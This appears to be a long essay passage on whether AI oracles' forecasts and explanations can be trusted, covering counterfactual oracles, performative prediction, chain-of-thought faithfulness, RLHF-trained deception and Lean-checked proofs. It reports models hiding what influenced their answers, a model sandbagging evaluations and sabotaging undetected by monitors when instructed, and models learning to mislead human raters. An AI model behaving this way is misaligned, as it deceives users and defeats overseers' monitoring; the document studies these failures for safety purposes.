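Their first design is the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random process decides, with some small probability, to hide the answer from everyone. If this happens, an automatic system waits to see what occurs, compares it with the hidden answer and scores the oracle. In all other cases, the oracle gets a score of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The score is

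R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if it doesn't.

Only hidden answers affect the score, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Suppose the bank has a 20 per cent chance of failing when there is no forecast. An answer of 95 per cent would score −2.41, compared with −0.50 for the honest answer. The oracle can no longer score −0.20 by causing a run, because depositors never see the answers that count.

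Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the predictions stayed hidden, the profits were fixed at 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of its original figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6 and the network published a forecast of 6, the company made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

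The design's first drawback is that the oracle accurately describes what would happen if nobody heard from it, but its users do hear from it. It would have had to predict 10.5 to match the company's actual profit after publication.

This can be an advantage for warnings, because a health official deciding whether to act wants to know how many people will fall ill if nobody acts on the forecast. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a partial version for medical AI, in which the system gives less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. The system then has less to learn from. This problem is worse for the counterfactual oracle, which learns only from hidden answers. If 1 per cent of answers stay hidden, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 answers the oracle can learn from.

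Plans are much harder to handle than forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer stays hidden. So people would sometimes have to carry out a large plan without seeing the oracle's assessment of it, which defeats the purpose of having them check the plan first.

Users must also not put a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The design changes only how the oracle chooses its answer, so publishing an accurate answer can still cause harm. If a bank has a 60 per cent risk of failing when no forecast is published, publishing that figure could still start a run.

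### Answers too short to manipulate anyone

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no or the names of companies. It can't send a message that would persuade people to release it unless that message is on the list.

The oracle's score must depend only on the current question. Otherwise, it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If nobody can check the first half separately, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message.

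This design can answer some questions whose right answers are hard to recognise. For example, an oracle could pick a research project from a list. The funders then support that project and another chosen at random, and score the oracle on how much better its choice performed. Funding the second project adds to the cost each time.

People read these answers, so the design doesn't prevent self-fulfilling predictions. If the question is whether a bank will fail, a "yes" is enough to start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

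A 5-bit answer protects users from persuasive explanations only by leaving no room for any explanation of a plan, which is the larger drawback for Karnofsky's proposal. English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so a page of 3,000 letters carries about 3,000 bits.

### Scoring rules for forecasts that change events

Other researchers have tried to keep the forecasts public and correct the scoring. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020 and described two kinds of solution. A forecast is performatively optimal if it scores best after accounting for its own effect on the outcome. It is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better against the outcomes it produces. At the first bank, 20 and 95 per cent are both stable, but 95 per cent has the better log score.

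For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as designers like, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. But these rules reward precision very unevenly. A human forecaster might earn millions for precision near 67 per cent and a few cents near 50 per cent, and an AI trained this way might be much worse at predicting some probabilities than others. The researchers prove that every scoring rule that achieves this accuracy has the same problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. And if several forecasts about a bank would be accurate, the rule still favours either the highest or the lowest.

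In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also proposes a simple class of scoring rules for predictions with two possible outcomes. In his model, which includes audits, these rules remove the reward for manipulation.

Another approach is to train the oracle to be stable instead of optimal. Developers publish a forecast, observe how often the event happens, and train the oracle to match that frequency in its next forecast, without rewarding it for changing the frequency. After enough rounds, the forecast can settle at an accurate value. At the bank that Oesterheld and colleagues describe, the forecast chance of a run settles at 10 per cent if the first forecast was below 60 per cent, and at 90 per cent if it was above. A careless first guess can therefore lead to a run even though no part of the system is trying to cause one. The developers also need many similar banks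 to learn from.

### Asking about each choice separately

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. In a simplified example from Boeken and colleagues, Covid-19 cases will surge unless the government introduces social distancing, which it does only if a forecast puts the chance of a surge above 50 per cent. A forecast above 50 per cent is therefore wrong because the government responds by preventing the surge, while any lower forecast is wrong because the government does nothing and cases surge. The forecaster can avoid this by making two predictions, that cases will surge without distancing and that they won't surge with it. Both are correct whatever the government does.

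An oracle that proposes plans would predict the result of each option and leave the choice to the user. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules still fail to ensure honest forecasts. Suppose one treatment succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and the user picks whichever has the better forecast. If the oracle reports both figures honestly, the user picks the first treatment, and the oracle's expected quadratic penalty is 0.25. If it instead says that the first treatment succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the user picks the second, and the penalty falls to about 0.19 because a treatment that usually fails has a more predictable result. The user never tries the first treatment, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false.

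Boeken and colleagues propose two solutions. The first is to score the oracle mainly on how well things turn out for the user, with a bonus for accuracy that is too small to make a worse option score higher than a better one. In this example, lying about the first treatment would halve the main part of the score. But designers must be able to put a number on how good each outcome is and know the smallest difference in expected value between any two options. The first requirement is the specification problem that Karnofsky hoped a human reader would make less dangerous.

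The second is to estimate how unpredictable the event was and subtract that from the penalty, so that the oracle is scored only on its error. The oracle then gains nothing by choosing an event that is easier to predict. But the estimate needs at least two observed outcomes for each option that people try, and a plan that people carry out once provides only one. The correction also doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good or bad. At the first bank, forecasts of 20 and 95 per cent both have zero error, so the oracle would no longer gain by causing the run, but it wouldn't gain by avoiding it either.

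## Whether the explanation is the system's reason or one that people accept

Karnofsky wanted a fixed printing routine so that no part of the system would score an explanation by how people respond to it. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he and Yudkowsky discussed whether such a routine could work.

Karnofsky's test case was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power, but Karnofsky hoped its exact equations would make the disagreement more precise.

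Yudkowsky replied that a printing routine for AIXI would be impossible. AIXI predicts its observations by combining a huge number of programs, each of which only has to predict the next 0 or 1 from the sensors. One program might model the world as atoms and another as giant moving paperclips. AIXI's plans are just strings of output signals, and nothing in the programs marks which part stands for a street or a patient, so the routine couldn't name anything.

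Karnofsky answered that he wasn't recommending AIXI, and Yudkowsky agreed that other designs don't necessarily share its problems. That still left Yudkowsky's more general claim that putting an alien planner's calculations into words seems to require reasoning about what people will understand.

The difficulty of explaining a plan depends on whether the designers know what the planner's numbers represent. The programmers defined every number in the nine-leaf chess tree, so the routine can fill in a template such as "Move A: Black's best reply leaves White at +1" without any information about the reader. A neural network's numbers get their meanings during training, and nobody tells the designers what those meanings are. People couldn't understand the raw numbers, so the designers need a translator, which has to choose among many possible wordings by some standard.

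Yudkowsky is probably right that a good translator needs a model of its readers. He suggested that people reason about the effects of their words whenever they talk, even though it doesn't feel that way. But a system can model its readers without having a goal for what they do. Dictionary editors have to know which words readers find hard, but they don't need to care what readers do after looking one up. Karnofsky's design could therefore work if designers score the translator only on how accurately it describes the planner's calculation. The design has a problem if they can't measure that accuracy, or if they score the translator on readers' approval because approval is easier to collect.

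### Reasoning in words

Before answering a hard question, a current language model usually writes a chain of thought, which is working written in ordinary language. If the answer comes from those written steps, a user can read the computation directly, without the translator.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines an explanation's faithfulness as the extent to which its written steps match the reasoning mechanisms the model actually used. An explanation can be unfaithful even if every step in it is correct. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying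 the 1 and adding the tens, which is a good method but not the one it had used.

Researchers can rarely trace a whole computation like this. Instead, they usually plant one cause and see whether the model mentions it:

1. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as having influenced it.
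4. They check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of influenced answers that acknowledge the hint, divided by the number of all influenced answers.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint on questions from two standard exams for AI systems. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 per cent of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had changed it. The explanations that left out the hint were also longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily honest.

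Chen and colleagues also tried training models on whether their final answers were right. This improved faithfulness a little and then stopped helping. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 questions, and the hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and varied with the kind of hint, but it had almost no relationship with model size.

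| Hint | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone took this option from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

Models' explanations were more likely to disclose the use of a leaked answer key than deference to a professor. Deference is more worrying for an oracle's users, because a user who mentions a favourite plan gives the oracle a hint similar to the professor's opinion.

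These percentages depend partly on how acknowledgement is judged. Young got 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge counted more kinds of acknowledgement. He also judged the same answers in two ways. The first method, which starts by searching for telltale words and accepts any match, gave 82.6 per cent overall and 97.3 per cent for the professor hint. The second, which used an AI judge to assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 69.7 and 53.9 per cent. Reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the answer as independently reached could pass the first test and fail the second.

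Young also used a rough keyword count to compare how often acknowledgements appeared in the chain of thought and in the final answer shown to the user. They appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young thinks that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. Another possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. Either way, a user who reads only the final explanation of a plan misses evidence that was in the chain of thought.

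Hint tests also check for just one cause. A model that admits to following the professor may also have been influenced by things nobody planted, and an answer that switches to the hinted option by chance counts as unfaithful if the model doesn't mention the hint. Other tests avoid some of these problems. Suppose a model answers yes both when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine and when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube, and gives a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't have determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* looks for inconsistencies of this kind in ordinary questions, and finds that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful, but not entirely so. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic instead cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes. If the answer stays the same, the written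 steps probably didn't produce it. By Young's account, they found that how much the answer depended on the written steps varied a great deal between tasks.

Qing Lyu and colleagues came closest to Karnofsky's printing routine with a method in which a language model translates the question into a short computer program, and running the program produces the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the answer followed from the translated question, but it doesn't explain why the model translated the question that way. The method also doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can write as a program.

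### What developers could see in 2026

Someone monitoring a model may not need a complete account of its computation. It can be enough if the chain of thought usually reveals bad behaviour, a weaker property that researchers call monitorability.

OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined in GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. Gizmodo quotes the more detailed system card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

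OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, so the results don't show that Astra's everyday explanations are less faithful. But the model is increasingly able to adjust its chain of thought, which makes the chain of thought weaker evidence whenever the model would score better by hiding something. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models other than reading the chain of thought.

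Astra also uses a looped design, which runs data through the same layers of the network repeatedly so that the model can do more computation between one written word and the next. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read the reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

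Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal numbers directly, offers a way to check a model's explanation without relying on the model's own account. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, describes a method for finding what a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. The researchers call this part of the network's activity the J-space. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space can also carry intermediate steps of reasoning that the model never writes.

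If a plan explanation mentions only cost while the J-space shows the model working on how to get the plan approved, the developers have good reason to distrust the explanation. Such comparisons could eventually provide the measure of accuracy that a translator needs. But Anthropic also reports that the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does. With the J-space blocked, the model still talked normally but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions. The method might therefore show the steps of a deliberate plan but miss the pattern recognition that made one option look promising. A judgement like AlphaFold's about a protein's shape could rest on such pattern recognition, with no verbal steps to recover.

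### Training on approval

An explanation can also go wrong because training favours whatever people approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs. Developers train a second program to predict those ratings, then train the model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

Suppose a share c of the model's answers are right, and that raters approve a share a of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is

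c·a + (1 − c)·f.

In an invented example, 50 per cent of the model's answers are right (c), and people approve 90 per cent of the right answers (a) and 40 per cent of the wrong ones (f). Overall approval is then 65 per cent. If the model learns to argue more convincingly for its wrong answers, so that f rises to 65 per cent, overall approval rises to 77.5 per cent with no increase in right answers. The incentive to be right also shrinks, because turning a wrong answer into a right one now raises its chance of approval (a − f) by 25 percentage points instead of 50.

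Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes each and access to the passage, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes each. They trained one version of the reading model with a reward based on general preferences between chatbots and another with a reward built for the task. They measured how often people accepted wrong answers, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

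| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The reading model learned to invent convincing statistics and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the judges tended to test it instead of following its logic, and its wrong programs often passed the judges' tests. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's clearer attempt passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but usually failed the first test a judge wrote.

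In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in this experiment. The training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that supplied the reward never received the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check whether they were. Some of the programming problems were also missing part of their text.

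Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, full stories and a newer model. Training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They didn't repeat the human judging or the other two experiments, and they changed several things at once. The newer model didn't game the reward even when they cut the stories again. They accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and report that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. They criticise the 2024 study for showing little about how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

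A reward program that receives an argument but not the story is in much the same position as an oracle's user who reads the explanation of a plan and can't check its claims about proteins. The repaired experiment suggests that rewarding approval can favor accuracy when the judge has the relevant evidence. This supports using approval for answers people can check, but Yudkowsky's users couldn't check theirs. One response is to train a model to write solutions that a separate verifier can check, so that the reward depends less on what persuades people.

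### Whether explanations help people reject bad advice

Karnofsky's procedure needs explanations that help users turn down bad plans. Researchers who study how people use AI advice have tested for years whether explanations help in this way, usually with questions that have a known answer.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues reported an influential experiment using tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, so that each could correct the other. One task used questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation of its top answer or its top two answers. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further. Explanations made people follow the AI more, including when it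 was wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes the same pattern, in which explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

Those two effects can cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, people accept 95 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. They get 76 questions right by agreeing with it and 8 by overruling it, for a total of 84. With explanations, they accept all of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones, so they get 80 right by agreeing and 4 by overruling, which is again 84. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that explanations made no difference, even though people accepted 16 wrong answers with explanations and 12 without.

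According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), earlier experiments show that explanations make people follow advice more often without making them better at telling good advice from bad. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reaches a similar view in its review of the field. In one study it covers, written explanations helped non-experts spot disinformation but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. People rely less on wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, though this takes more effort. Explanations that contrast the AI's choice with an alternative also reduce over-reliance, but they lead people to reject more good advice.

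Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked when people make the effort to check an AI's advice. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes over-reliance as often a reasonable trade-off, since checking takes work and the AI is usually right. On this view, an explanation helps when it makes checking easier. A line drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow it to see whether it reaches the exit. A paragraph about why the maze probably opens to the left makes the advice sound better, but the reader still has to solve the whole maze to check it.

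Fok and Weld give a hypothetical case in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that shows how much a checkable explanation can be worth. An AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations always let people see whether it is right. Avery, who is 80 per cent accurate alone, accepts the AI's correct answers and works out the rest, which gives

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82 per cent.

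Blake's accuracy rises from 50 per cent alone to 55 per cent. Both people improve with help from an AI that is nearly always wrong. In the law school experiment, by contrast, the AI was much better, but adding explanations that people couldn't use to check its answers brought no improvement.

### When the answer is right

These experiments mostly concern wrong answers, while the oracle in Yudkowsky's argument may give accurate ones. If an answer is right and acting on it is safe, an explanation does good by making people more willing to accept the answer, even if the explanation isn't faithful.

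But the user doesn't know whether the answer is right, and reads the explanation partly to find out. In the example with 100 questions, people without explanations accepted 88 answers, of which 76 (86 per cent) were right. With explanations, they accepted 96, of which 80 (83 per cent) were right. The explanations made a person's acceptance slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right, although people probably felt better informed.

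Unfaithful explanations of right answers also seem to be common. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but mentioned fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. Someone who checked only the final answers would have had no complaint and would not have known how much of the success came from the hints.

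An accurate explanation that omits the system's actual reason can mislead people when they apply it to a later decision. Suppose an oracle advises a town to lay a water pipe along a ridge and explains that repair crews can easily reach it there. Both the advice and the explanation are accurate. But the oracle's search had rejected lower routes because the ground floods, and the explanation doesn't mention this. Ten years later, the town builds a road through the valley and moves the pipe beside it, where crews can reach it even more easily. The original plan worked, but the explanation led the town to move the pipe onto ground that floods.

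A convincing explanation may also stop people from looking for side effects. The experiments couldn't test this, because their questions had one correct option and no consequences beyond the score. But participants checked less than they should have when the AI was wrong, and they would probably not be more careful about harms that the question didn't mention.

### When an unfaithful explanation is good enough

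One reply is that users need a good argument, whether or not it is how the oracle reached its answer. Mathematicians publish tidy proofs that leave out the guesses and dead ends, and nobody rejects a proof for this. The factors 83 and 97 prove that 8,051 isn't prime, whether the oracle found them by a clever method or by luck. The carrying method that Claude 3.5 Haiku described does show that 36 and 59 make 95.

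A reader can check an argument without knowing whether it was the system's real reason, provided the explanation includes everything the argument needs. A forced checkmate with every defence listed meets this condition, as does a formal proof, which a small program can check step by step. An oracle that wanted to mislead its user couldn't give a valid proof of a false statement, because none exists. It could still prove a true statement that differs slightly from the one the user cares about.

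Few plans come with an argument like that. An explanation might include the sentence "a search of 10,000 alternatives found none with fewer side effects". The user can't check this by reading the explanation, because it is a report about the oracle's own computation, and if the report isn't faithful, it gives no support for the plan. The claim "this compound is probably harmless" has a similar problem unless the user can test the compound, because its support depends on what the oracle examined and how well it judges harmfulness.

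A user can sort the claims in an explanation by imagining that the same text came from someone who wanted the plan to fail. For a bridge, the load calculation would be just as good, because an engineer can redo it from the drawings and published strengths of steel, however the oracle arrived at it. But the claim that the oracle looked for other hazards and found none would be no evidence from such a source. To check for other hazards, the engineer needs either a separate survey of the site or evidence that the oracle described its search faithfully.

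## Machine-checked proofs that nobody can follow

A user can rely on a formal proof without knowing how the oracle found it, because the proof is written in a language so exact that a small program can check every step.

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced proofs of famous mathematical claims that run to thousands of pages or millions of lines of code. Some passed a machine check before anyone had followed the argument. These proofs are the closest real cases to the answers a user would have to take on faith in Yudkowsky's example.

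### What goes into the checker and what comes out

The checker in nearly all of these cases was Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura developed at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Indian Express. Someone who wants Lean to check a theorem supplies three things:

1. Definitions of every term in the theorem. Many of these come from Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians share.
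2. The statement of the theorem.
3. A proof that gives a rule or an earlier theorem for every step.

A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the proof. In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel confirms that the function takes proofs of A and returns proofs of B, and repeats this kind of check until it has covered the whole proof or found a fault. These checks are mechanical and don't require understanding why the proof works.

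Only the kernel has to be reliable. An AI model can fill a proof with guesses, and the kernel will reject the bad ones. Lean has had bugs, but as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

When a proof passes Lean's check, the statement follows from Lean's axioms, given the definitions. Before relying on that result, a user has to rule out a few tricks. The keyword "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, and a writer can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part. Lean can list both kinds of assumption, so they are easy to catch. A writer can also change the statement into something easier to prove. Users in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* discuss Comparator, a tool that checks a submitted proof against a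 separate file containing the statement it was supposed to prove.

### Three lines that pass

Suppose an oracle plans a flight and offers this proof that the plane won't run out of fuel:

```
def fuelLeft (tank needed : Nat) : Nat := tank - needed
theorem never_short (tank needed : Nat) : 0 ≤ fuelLeft tank needed :=
  Nat.zero_le (fuelLeft tank needed)
```

The first line defines the fuel left as the amount in the tank minus the amount the flight needs. The next line states that the fuel left is never below zero, whatever the two amounts are. The last line proves this by citing a library theorem that no natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) is below zero.

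Lean accepts the proof, but a plane that takes off with 300 litres on a flight that needs 500 will still crash. Lean defines 300 − 500 as 0 for natural numbers, which can't be negative. The theorem is true of this kind of subtraction, but it doesn't show that the plane has enough fuel. The kernel ignores the theorem's name, "never_short".

The user wanted to know whether the tank held enough fuel. Nobody could prove that for all amounts, because it is false when 500 units are needed and the tank holds 300.

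*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a translator who turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into "there are infinitely many prime numbers" will get no warning, because both are true and Lean will accept a proof of either. Anyone who knows Lean would notice the mistake in a three-line file, but it is harder to notice in a long one.

They also describe a case from the spring of 2026, when Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 verified pieces of Lean. In its paper, Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements in one book as done. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, had accepted every piece, but Jack McCarthy, who looked through that book's statements, couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check whether the translations were faithful.

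### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematicians had dealt with unreadable proofs before. Referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and couldn't certify all of it. Hales and others then wrote a formal version, which took about 20 work-years. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to produce a 200-terabyte proof that settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that can be the side lengths of a right-angled triangle.

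AI has made formal proofs much faster to write. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines. The announcements below concern new results, and machines have checked some of them much more thoroughly than others.

| Claim | Announced | Released | Checked by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down | 8 September | 166-page paper and Lean code | The theorem, but not the paper's argument |
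| Results in 722 manuscripts | 6 October | The manuscripts, with Lean code for some | 300 main results |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | None of the 1,147-page proof | Nothing in public |
| The Riemann Hypothesis | 20 November | About 17 million lines of Lean | The whole proof |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning the equations break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* cites OpenAI as saying that writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

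The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations. OpenAI's proof establishes the two that let the mathematician choose the force on the fluid. It doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down with no force on it, which many people would take to be the problem. A mathematician can see this from the formal statement, but it isn't apparent to a reader who hears only that an AI has solved Navier–Stokes.

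Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code compiled and that mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct. He also said that the paper "is not written for humans" and so far doesn't teach them much.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that their reasoning differs. In one step, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using derivatives up to four orders higher, while the Lean version uses derivatives up to five orders higher, so its result is weaker. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

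They blame the way AI systems write formal proofs. The system keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and uses the written proof only as a guide. To show this, they gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, as setting x to 0 shows. ChatGPT returned Lean code that passed because it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the code passed might have concluded that the written proof was right.

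Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The 166 pages that are supposed to explain the theorem still need ordinary review. A mathematician who used the paper's stronger bound in another proof would be relying on something that the Lean code doesn't establish.

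OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after publishing them, because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two relied on. A kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Of the remaining 719, 419 had no formal proof of their main result when The Indian Express reported on them in October, and some of those results are probably wrong. Researchers also found explanations in the manuscripts that made no sense and results that other people had already published, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics*.

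The Yang–Mills result is also only a claim. Yang–Mills theory is the framework behind much of particle physics, and one of the Clay problems is to determine whether it has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists, but it gave the proof to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it. The committee said it would like to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. At the end of October, nobody else could examine it.

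### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it would determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He posted a four-page note and the Lean files, but no proof that a person could read. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, a machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at ten minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take about 14 years. Alpöge said he was not an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his own account of them "might make zero sense".

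The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in a statement endorsed by the non-profit that develops Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files without errors and published a log of the checks. Nanoda, a checker written separately in another language, accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

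The checkers also had to confirm that the theorem proved was the Riemann Hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the statement is identical to the one already in Mathlib, and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. People wrote the Mathlib statement well before the proof existed, as part of the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Claude's argument.

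The statement takes only a couple of lines, but writing it required care. For example, it excludes the number 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but must have a value in Lean.

According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the repeat checks completed by 22 November had found no errors, but some were still running, including another pass of the full proof through Lean's own kernel. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation of the methods, so people may soon be able to follow the argument.

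### Certainty without understanding

Yudkowsky was right that some reasons are too large for a person to read, but people don't necessarily have to take the answers on faith. In the Riemann case, a mathematician who has never seen the argument has excellent grounds for believing the conclusion, because people can read the short statement and test the checkers. Those grounds don't depend on Claude's honesty or Alpöge's understanding.

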